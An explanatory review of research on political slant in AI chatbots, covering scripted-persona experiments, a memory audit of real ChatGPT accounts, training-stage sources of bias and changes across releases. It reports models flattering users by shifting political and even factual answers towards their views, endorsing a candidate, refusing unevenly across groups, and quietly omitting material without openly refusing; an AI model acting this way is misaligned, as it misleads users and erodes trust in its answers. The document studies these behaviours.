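Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three models that anyone can download, from Google (Gemma 4), Mistral and DeepSeek. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. In a typical abortion conversation, a simulated user chatted for seven turns and revealed a view without naming a party. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The users ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal,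 and some revealed nothing before asking. Timoneda ran each script 50 times on each model.

Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. Timoneda sorted the results into five types:

| Type | Who gets a position | Does the position depend on the user? | Systems on abortion |
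|---|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes | GPT |
| Fixed position | Most users | No | None |
| Selective abstainer | Some groups more than others | It may or may not | Claude |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes | Grok, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Abstainer | Almost nobody | No | Gemma |

GPT took a position in 93% of its answers on abortion. Its average was 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing, 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. The shifts were nearly symmetrical, at 1.6 points towards liberals and 2.0 towards conservatives. This is only one model on one topic, but GPT had room to move in both directions, so the result supports the ceiling explanation for the eightfold difference that Törnberg and Schimmel found.

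Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those conservatives got an answer against abortion and others got one in favour of legal abortion. Gemma refused all 900 times.

Researchers often score a refusal as the midpoint, which can make very different systems look alike. A system that never takes a position, one that gives everyone the same moderate view, and one that agrees with whoever is asking could all average 5, the midpoint. DeepSeek refused 76% of the time, so its average looks moderate. When it did take a position, its answers averaged 0.1, close to a total ban, for strongly conservative users and as high as 8.2 for other groups.

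Excluding refusals can leave a small, unrepresentative set of answers. DeepSeek's pattern is based on fewer than 200 answers. When Timoneda replaced each refusal with whatever score would most weaken the result, only GPT's shift on abortion remained. Under a milder assumption, every system's shift remained except Claude's.

"Refusal" is also a harsh word for a balanced summary, which many people would consider the best reply to a contested moral question, so a high refusal rate doesn't make a system unhelpful or biased. A large difference in refusal rates between conservative and liberal users is harder to defend, because the system is treating them unequally whatever its answers are called.

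A system may also take sides before it declines to take a position. When users summed up their views shortly before the abortion question, DeepSeek's replies to those summaries averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Many of these users would have received some agreement, then a refusal to take a position on abortion.

A system's type can change with the topic. Claude refused nearly everyone on Catalan independence, while DeepSeek answered most users and moved towards their views. On pizza, all six systems moved towards the user's taste. Since they can tell users what they want to hear, their restraint on abortion probably comes from training or instructions.

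On a climate change scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, the answers from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral differed by no more than 0.2 points between strong sceptics and users who fully accepted the science. Gemma's positions also matched the evidence, but it avoided taking one with sceptics about half the time. Grok averaged 6.8 with strong sceptics and 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing. Tailoring answers to sceptics doesn't explain the whole gap, because Grok's average also fell to 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the science. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

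Timoneda's simulated users also asked about gun control at the end of the abortion conversations. Only Grok's answers followed the view on abortion that the user had expressed earlier. (An earlier release, Grok 3, had accommodated liberals as well as conservatives on abortion.)

### Memory in real accounts

The Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project studied real ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the midterms, they installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

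One answer of each kind would not be enough. ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, so the two would differ even if memory had no effect. The repeated answers show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. Suppose the judges, who rated slant from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), gave one user these scores (all invented):

- **Memory off:** 0 and −0.5
- **Memory on:** −1 and −1.5

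The average gap between an answer with memory on and one with memory off is 1.0 across the four possible pairs. The gap between two answers with the same setting is 0.5, so the effect of memory is 1.0 minus 0.5, or 0.5.

In the real data, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This shows that memory changed the slant of the answers, but it doesn't show in which direction. To find the direction, the researchers compared the answers with each participant's party, which they had never shared with ChatGPT. Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side.

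Some answers changed more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the model recommended the Democratic candidate and the answer scored −3. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it is not typical. Both outright endorsements in the audit came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory makes endorsements more likely.

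These figures are preliminary and measure only the effect of memory. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location. The researchers also wrote the questions, so the audit doesn't measure any effect of how partisans phrase their own.

### Why scripted partisans get more agreement

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) reported much larger effects in *AI Pandering*. They used a DeepSeek model to play five Americans, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, who argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The personas pushed their views hard but never named their ideology. The chatbots converged on the persona's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

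That range overstates the bias because the DeepSeek persona itself decided when it had won the argument, and because some of its positions were easy to accept. The liberal persona argued that US elections are secure, which the evidence supports, and the right-wing activist argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, which few would dispute.

The researchers ended each session with a factual question, which gives clearer evidence because the correct answer was the same for every persona. They asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with an outright "no" about 60% to 70% of the time for the most conservative persona, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. In its softer answers, it typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. When asked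 whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT answered no to almost every persona.

A 60% to 90% rate of agreement can't be converted into standard deviations, so the two studies are not as far apart as they look from the numbers. But their designs still give good reason to expect a real difference. The personas were consistent partisans who argued for many turns, while a real user's memory may contain recipes, spreadsheets and hardly any politics. MIT News describes research in which earlier conversations made models mirror a user's political views only if those conversations revealed something about the views. Users in that research said the models understood their politics correctly about half the time.

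The Princeton average therefore probably includes both users whose politics ChatGPT could infer and users whose politics it could not. If memory revealed the politics of only a quarter of them (a figure assumed for illustration) and had no effect on the rest, the shift for that quarter would be 0.4 standard deviations. That would be four times the reported average, but still far from telling people whatever they want to hear.

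The tasks also differed, since the personas were trying to win an argument, while many of the Princeton questions asked for information, such as where the candidates stood on corruption. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit for ordinary use. They also tested GPT-4o, an older model, so changes to ChatGPT could explain some of the gap.

They looked for the same behaviour in 7,674 political conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT, excluding requests for one-sided writing. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 for liberal terms such as "undocumented worker" to +1 for conservative ones such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average, and the result was almost the same after they accounted for the topic. Repeating a user's term can change how an answer frames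 an issue, even if the answer doesn't support the user's view. The Princeton audit could not detect this because everyone sent the same questions. People who argue about politics with ChatGPT in their own words may therefore get more slanted answers than the Princeton average suggests.

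## Where in a model's training does the slant come from?

Slant can enter at every stage of training. Experiments show that pretraining text can shift a model's political answers, and that training on example answers quickly sets its default positions. Training on comparisons between pairs of answers can then move those positions further, if the preferred answers differ politically from the rejected ones. Researchers mostly have to infer how much each stage contributes to the lean of ChatGPT or Gemini, because the developers don't publish the training data. The best evidence comes from smaller models that researchers can download, retrain and test between stages.

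### Pretraining text

The most direct test is to give a model more partisan text and see whether its answers change. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues ran this test on models that are now very old and found that the models' political scores moved towards the lean of the added text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports that the lean of the text also predicted how the models behaved on contested topics.

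A more recent experiment used state propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with Llama 2, whose training data contained little Chinese. They continued pretraining copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages. They then gave each copy ordinary post-training in English.

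After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets had a weaker effect. The contrast with news on the same topics suggests that the model learned the government's presentation of events, not just the events. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. A model trained on little Chinese text is also probably easier to influence than one trained on a lot.

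State-coordinated news is already common in training data. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open dataset to such news. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

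English training data also has a political slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three models whose developers had released it. Two AI models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of them acting as the tie-breaker.

| Training text | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
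|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers for OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | Paired answers for OLMo 3 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles in a test set of news articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

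Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the text with the models' answers to 239 policy statements, grouped into eight issues such as migration and welfare. Strong positions in the text and in the models' answers mostly fell on the same issues, with an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't show that each model got its positions from its own training data, because the four pretraining collections resembled one another even more closely (0.96). A model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well.

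Pretraining text probably contributes to the left lean, since the text leans left and experiments show that added text can shift a model's political lean. Measuring how much it contributes would be expensive, because researchers would have to rebalance a whole collection of pretraining text, train a new model on it and see how much of the lean remained.

### Example answers

A pretrained model can continue a trade union leaflet or a free-market editorial, each in its own style. It then learns from example answers which style to use when somebody asks a question.

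In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy about 11 topics, using 550 questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

The choice of example answers made a large difference. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. That share was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of AI-written tasks and answers, barely changed its neutral share but raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points.

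Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions. But 67% of the relevant answers in Alpaca were supportive, while 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, probably because the version of ChatGPT that wrote them tended to avoid taking sides. A developer can therefore accidentally copy how another model handles political topics.

"Supportive" answers here can be left-wing or right-wing, depending on the question. A model that tends to agree would look progressive when asked about immigration and conservative when asked about longer prison sentences. The experiment shows that example answers can set a model's positions, but not that they usually push models left.

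The example answers used in OLMo 3's post-training contained less political material than its pretraining text, but that material was far more one-sided, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Ceron and colleagues found that the model's positions already leaned left before post-training, though less strongly, so the example answers probably strengthened the lean rather than creating it.

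### How judgments become a score

Timoneda describes a common version of the next stage, in which the model generates four to nine answers to a question and human annotators rank them from best to worst. Training needs far more judgments than people can provide, so developers use the rankings to train a reward model that scores answers to questions.

Only the difference between two scores matters. The reward model's predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

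1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the selective answer, which mentioned only the benefits of the minimum wage, to the balanced one. Training adjusts the scores until the selective answer is about 0.4 points ahead, because a gap of 0.4 gives it a 60% chance of being preferred.

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this process. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

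old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is larger when the developer gives more weight to the score and less to the penalty.

Suppose the assistant originally gave only the selective and balanced answers, each half the time. If β is 1, it will now give the selective answer 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. If β is 5, it will give the selective answer about 88% of the time, far more often than raters preferred it.

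Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage usually changed political positions less than the example answers had. They trained models on two popular collections of paired answers, using three different methods, and called the changes minimal. That seems too strong for some topics. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 points with a reward model and by 27 with one of the other methods. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's 15-point effect on immigration.

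The changes were often small because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same position and differed mainly in style. (For the same reason, the 4.5 ratio in OLMo's paired answers doesn't show that this stage pushed the model left. If the preferred and rejected answers lean left equally, choosing between them teaches the model nothing about politics.)

To test the effect of a real political difference, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained a model to prefer the supportive answers. With direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, support on immigration rose by about 53 points. With a reward model, support hardly changed, apparently because training penalised the model for moving away from its starting version. When the researchers weakened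 this penalty, the model moved further.

The effect of preference training therefore depends on both the pairs and the settings, and outsiders know neither for the leading assistants. Raters' politics could matter far more in one company's training than in another's.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income people. This was an early sign that what the feedback rewards might affect a model's politics. But such feedback usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so the finding couldn't show which of them had caused the shift.

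### Does training for truth push models left?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to isolate truthfulness. They first tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, using 13,855 pairs of AI-written political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

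They then trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. The training data came from four sources: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts written by AI. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each source. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

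One explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often true, so a model that learns to recognise truth will score them higher. This may well be part of the answer for climate change, but it doesn't fit the other topics well. The gap was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and on the death penalty the right-leaning statements scored higher. Science can't settle whether unions should have more power or whether the state should execute murderers.

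Biased training data could also cause the slant. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one data source and less than 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed this content before training the 12 models, so openly political examples can't explain much of the result.

The reward models might also have learned to judge style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained the word "not" more often, a model could learn to give statements with that word lower scores and appear to have a political preference. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model using only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, but not consistently when trained on the other three sources. Style therefore probably explains part of the result, though such a simple model would miss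 subtler features such as tone. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, made the left-leaning ones more persuasive.

Finally, the lean may come from pretraining. A reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's values. They examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In earlier work, they had used two of these to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one preferred versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same judgments.

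When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on about 77,000 comparisons, this difference narrowed at first and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it, except when one of the models was Alibaba's Qwen. They measured how strongly the models favored words about achievement and words about relationships, not left and right, so their work doesn't retest the truthfulness result, but it does make inheritance a serious possibility.

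All 12 of the truthfulness models started from Pythia, whose pretraining text had the highest left-to-right ratio of the four collections that Ceron and colleagues examined. But the Pythia model they tested leaned left less consistently in its answers than the other models did. Retraining the same models with the true and false labels swapped could separate the explanations. The lean should reverse if learning the truth causes it, but mostly remain if it comes from pretraining.

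### Why preference training rewards agreement

Preference training can also produce sycophancy. Timoneda explains that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a user's stated beliefs, and that the model generalises from their choices.

Raters can make a model sycophantic even if they are politically balanced. Suppose half of them want a higher minimum wage and half oppose it. Each tells the assistant their opinion, asks about the policy and picks the better of two answers. If raters on both sides tend to pick the answer they agree with, their choices for and against the higher wage cancel out. But both groups favor the answer that agrees with the user, and the user's opinion is part of the question, so the reward model learns to give agreement a high score. Hiring a balanced group of raters could therefore remove a fixed partisan lean without removing the sycophancy.

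Raters can reward answers they agree with even when they aren't looking for flattery. Someone who already believes that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs may honestly find an answer saying so clearer and better informed. Timoneda connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Raters' approval is a stand-in for the quality of an answer, and past some point, training a model harder to win approval makes its answers worse.

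Other training stages may also contribute to sycophancy. Bhatia and colleagues note that AI-written example answers are often overly agreeable. Pretraining could play a part because an article or forum thread that starts from a conservative point of view often keeps it, and a model trained to predict text will learn that pattern. All six systems that Timoneda tested also moved towards the user's taste in pizza, so the cause is probably a general tendency to agree rather than something specific to politics.

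### Do models reflect their creators?

Models from different countries and companies also differ politically, so some researchers have looked for the cause in the people who build them. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model rated how positively its description portrayed the person. The researchers tagged the people by the causes they were known for and compared the average ratings.

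Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly critical of people known for opposing China's government. Models also differed within countries. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects may be fairly small in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

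The study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the politics of anyone who built the models, and they say they did not aim to identify causes. A Russian model that supports only Russian and English may have been trained on proportionally more Russian text, which could give it a Russian outlook without any instruction from its developer. The gap between Gemini and Grok is harder to explain by language or country, but the companies may have chosen different training text as well as different example answers. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also closer to Grok than to Gemini, which most people would not predict from the companies' reputations.

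Bladon and Bent came closer to separating the stages by testing seven models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models showed little preference between countries. After it, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no clear preference on China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1, even when asked in English.

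Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their developer's home country. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, but its result is strong evidence that post-training can produce a national preference that the pretrained model did not show.

Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in post-training, but they acknowledge that a pretrained model could have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. The Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues is a reason to take that possibility seriously. They changed only the pretraining text and gave every version the same kind of post-training, yet the finished models answered differently. Pretraining may leave a model able to express many political views, some more readily than others, while post-training determines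 which ones users normally see.

Even a shift that clearly happens in post-training isn't necessarily deliberate. Alibaba might have instructed its annotators to favour China, but it might also have hired annotators who already did, removed answers that could break Chinese law, or copied example answers from another model. Any of these could produce the same change in Qwen's answers, so tests of the finished model can't establish what Alibaba intended.

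## Has the slant changed over time?

Grok's slant has changed, mostly to the right. The evidence of change in the other leading assistants is weaker. Several studies find a small rightward movement, but one finds that ChatGPT moved left over roughly the same period. Some of the rightward movement may come from models hedging more rather than taking more right-leaning positions.

### Why an answer changes

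Suppose an assistant gives a balanced answer about a $15 minimum wage in March but mentions only the benefits in June. The developer may have released a new model, or changed the existing model, the system prompt or a filter without telling anyone. The assistant may have found different articles on the web. Or nothing may have changed, since an assistant's answers to the same question vary anyway.

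Each explanation needs its own test. To measure random variation, researchers ask the same question several times in quick succession. To measure the effect of a new release, they ask the old and new versions identical questions, ideally using the dated identifiers that some developers give each version. An unannounced change has no known date, so researchers keep asking the same version the same questions for weeks and look for a sudden, lasting shift. To isolate the effect of search, they compare the same model's answers with and without it.

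Researchers can do most of this only while a model is still available. Metaxa and Engler point out that if nobody asked a model a question last year, researchers can't find out now how it would have answered then. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so Timoneda could compare it with a later release of Grok only because conversations with it were already saved.

### Changes from day to day

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far that list was from the model's average for the same question over the whole period.

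Some models' answers shifted suddenly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and stayed shifted. OpenAI's switch to a newer version of GPT-4o explains the October change, but the researchers found no clear cause for the other two. The change on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Two rival companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, so the study's own set-up may be responsible.

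The shifts were also mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered questions about vote shares in the coming election by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it typically apologised and declined to predict. The distance measure detects changes in wording like this one, but not whether an answer has moved left or right.

Answers varied from day to day even when the models were offline and set to minimise randomness. A difference between one answer in July and one in October is therefore very weak evidence of a change. Models with web search usually varied more than offline ones. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because a length limit cut off many of the searching version's replies before they reached an answer.

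A more recent daily study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), did measure direction. It used the ordinary chat interfaces of Mistral, Gemini and Claude. Twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterms, five chatbot set-ups scored 40 actions of the last four presidential administrations from −5 (very harmful to the country in the long run) to +5 (very beneficial). They also scored 15 hypothetical reforms on a separate scale, making 16,500 judgments in all.

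Vasilyev measured drift by comparing the average gap between scores from different days with the gap between two scores from the same day, much as the Princeton audit measured the effect of ChatGPT's memory. In a hypothetical example, if a chatbot's scores for an action differ by 1 point within a day and by 2 points when given 25 days apart, the gap has grown by 1 point.

In the real data, two scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini. The gap was slightly larger for scores one day apart, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the actions every day. From then until day 25, it grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points. Switching models made a bigger difference, usually 0.67 to 0.88 points.

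The larger changes came from the services themselves. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. Mistral's comments grew to about three times their previous length or more, its confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale, and the average distance of its scores from zero fell from 3.2 to 2.5. A renamed option was almost the only sign of the change in the interface.

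On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5's scores moved towards zero for all four administrations. The share of scores that were exactly zero, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, and words such as "uncertain" appeared in about twice as many comments as usual. The scores returned to normal on the day of the release. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause. Anyone who had tested Opus 5 only on those days would have found it noticeably more neutral.

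### Sudden refusals

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks what models refuse to say. About every two weeks, it asks them to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records the refusals. A refusal suggests that a model treats the subject as sensitive, but it doesn't show which side the model favours.

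Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, but GPT-5's did not rise. On 2 September, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded a jump in GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion from zero to 20%. Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler write that the rate returned to normal a week later.

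These percentages are based on very few pages. The 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-5's stated reason was medical details such as dosages. The researchers collected at most ten pages per topic, so the jump on Israel was about four pages at most. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, although it repeated many longer pages.

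Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by running several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. A page with a 75% chance of refusal will get through one attempt in four, so a single check every two weeks can easily miss a refusal or make a long-standing one look new.

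The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. But the repeated runs all came after the increase, so they can't show how often GPT-4.1 would have refused the same pages in August. The evidence linking the increase to events in Texas is weaker still. With 421 topics, refusals on some will spike by chance during a related news story, and OpenAI announced no change of policy.

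### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

In a 2025 study, Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu ran the Political Compass test thousands of times on several versions of ChatGPT. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 remained in the libertarian left but moved significantly to the right over time.

Liu and colleagues suggested new training data, updates to the chatbot, and its interactions with users as possible causes of the shift. Users' conversations don't retrain a model by themselves, so they would matter only if OpenAI used them in a later update. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* quotes a caution that the cause of such shifts is hard to isolate.

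*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period, using 4,000 answers from dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The newer models appeared less left-leaning but still produced progressive personality profiles.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, tested three of the same four models and found almost the reverse. They gave the Political Compass to each model in English and Spanish. These are the economic scores, where a lower number is further left:

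| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.7 | −3.3 |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, ChatGPT moved right when tested in English and left when tested in Spanish. GPT-5.2 was the furthest left in both languages, and also the most libertarian on the social scale.

These scores are an imperfect measure of the models' default answers, though. They appear to be averages across six roles that the researchers told the models to play, five of them from Argentine politics, such as a Peronist and a libertarian. GPT-5.2 might score further left partly because it plays a Peronist more convincingly. The result is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT has moved steadily right, but it is not strong evidence that ChatGPT has moved left.

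Using GPT-3.5 as the starting point may also overstate the change. *Only a Little to the Left*, which analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models, found that the Political Compass exaggerates GPT-3.5's bias. If the test exaggerates the new model's lean less, it will show a move towards the centre that users would not have seen in ordinary answers.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than its earlier ones. This fits the finding by Aksoy and colleagues, but OpenAI designed both the models and the test.

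### Have mainstream assistants followed Washington?

*Changing Tunes* (2026) tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by asking the same 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and came from real changes in regulation. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more so on some topics and for some models. The shifts often coincided with new model releases. Over the same period, the answers became less certain and more hedged.

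Brookings, by contrast, found no evidence that mainstream chatbots had become more conservative as politics in Washington changed. In 2025, its researchers gave chatbots two political quizzes, using the same wording that the researcher David Rozado had used in 2024, and compared the results with his. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left.

Both findings could be correct. Brookings asked each question three times and kept the most common answer, a method that would detect a move from "agree" to "disagree" but could easily miss a small drift. Brookings also had less to compare for two of the chatbots, because Gemini consistently refused to choose an answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had.

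A model's political answers can change between releases as a side effect of other training decisions, so a small rightward drift doesn't show that companies were responding to the Trump administration, even if the timing fits.

### Grok's changes between releases

Grok is the exception among the mainstream chatbots that Brookings tested. Brookings cites a New York Times comparison of the versions of Grok released in May and July 2025. Between those releases, Elon Musk publicly promised to fix an answer he disliked. The July version's answers were further right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

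Brookings' own test found a clear rightward shift in Grok on the Political Compass. But Pew's quiz classified the same Grok as an "establishment liberal", a category on the left. The two quizzes cover different subjects, which may explain the difference.

Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July shows a more specific change. Simulated users had the same scripted conversation about abortion with both. On the scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), the answers that took a position averaged:

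| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (only two answers) | 0.8 |

Grok 3's answers agreed with users on both sides. Grok 4.3's answers still shifted towards the views of conservative users, but no longer towards those of liberal users. Its answers to moderate conservatives were less restrictive than Grok 3's, so the shift to the right did not apply to every user.

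The two versions also differed in which users they would take a position for. Grok 3 rarely took one until the user had pressed it twice, and then mostly for liberals. After the same pressure, Grok 4.3 took a position for 62% of moderate conservatives. These results cover one topic and depend on a single AI judge, but a drop of more than four points for strong liberals is too large to dismiss as a scoring quirk.

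### Changed positions or more hedging?

An average score can move right even if a model never changes sides. Suppose researchers score left-leaning answers −1, right-leaning answers +1, and balanced answers or refusals 0. Here are 100 answers from an old model and from two possible successors (all invented):

| Model | Left | Right | Balanced or refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.4 |
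| Successor that hedges more | 30 | 10 | 60 | −0.2 |
| Successor with different positions | 50 | 30 | 20 | −0.2 |

Both successors have moved right by the same amount. But when the hedging model takes a side, it still sides with the left 75% of the time, as the old model did, while the other successor's share has fallen to about 63%. To tell the two apart, researchers need to report separately how often a model takes a side and which side it takes.

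The five unusual days for Claude Opus 5 are a real example of the hedging pattern. On average, all the chatbots in Vasilyev's study scored the actions of Obama and Biden above zero and those of both Trump administrations below it. (This doesn't prove bias, because the actions differ and Claude Opus 5 helped select them.) On those days, Opus 5's scores for every president moved towards zero, which narrowed the gap between the parties. A simple measure of partisan slant would have recorded a shift to the right, although Opus 5 had mainly become less willing to call any president's actions good or bad.

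Greater caution could also explain the drift in *Changing Tunes*, because the models hedged more as their answers moved right. Caution can affect forced-choice questionnaires too. On the Political Compass, a model that starts choosing "agree" instead of "strongly agree" will usually score closer to the centre.

So the rightward drift of the mainstream assistants probably at least partly reflects greater caution. The evidence that assistants other than Grok have adopted conservative positions is weak.

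Models can hedge more without refusing more. In AI Watchman's tests, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had said it wanted GPT-5 to refuse less. Dai and colleagues found that newer models more often replaced or left out material without openly refusing.

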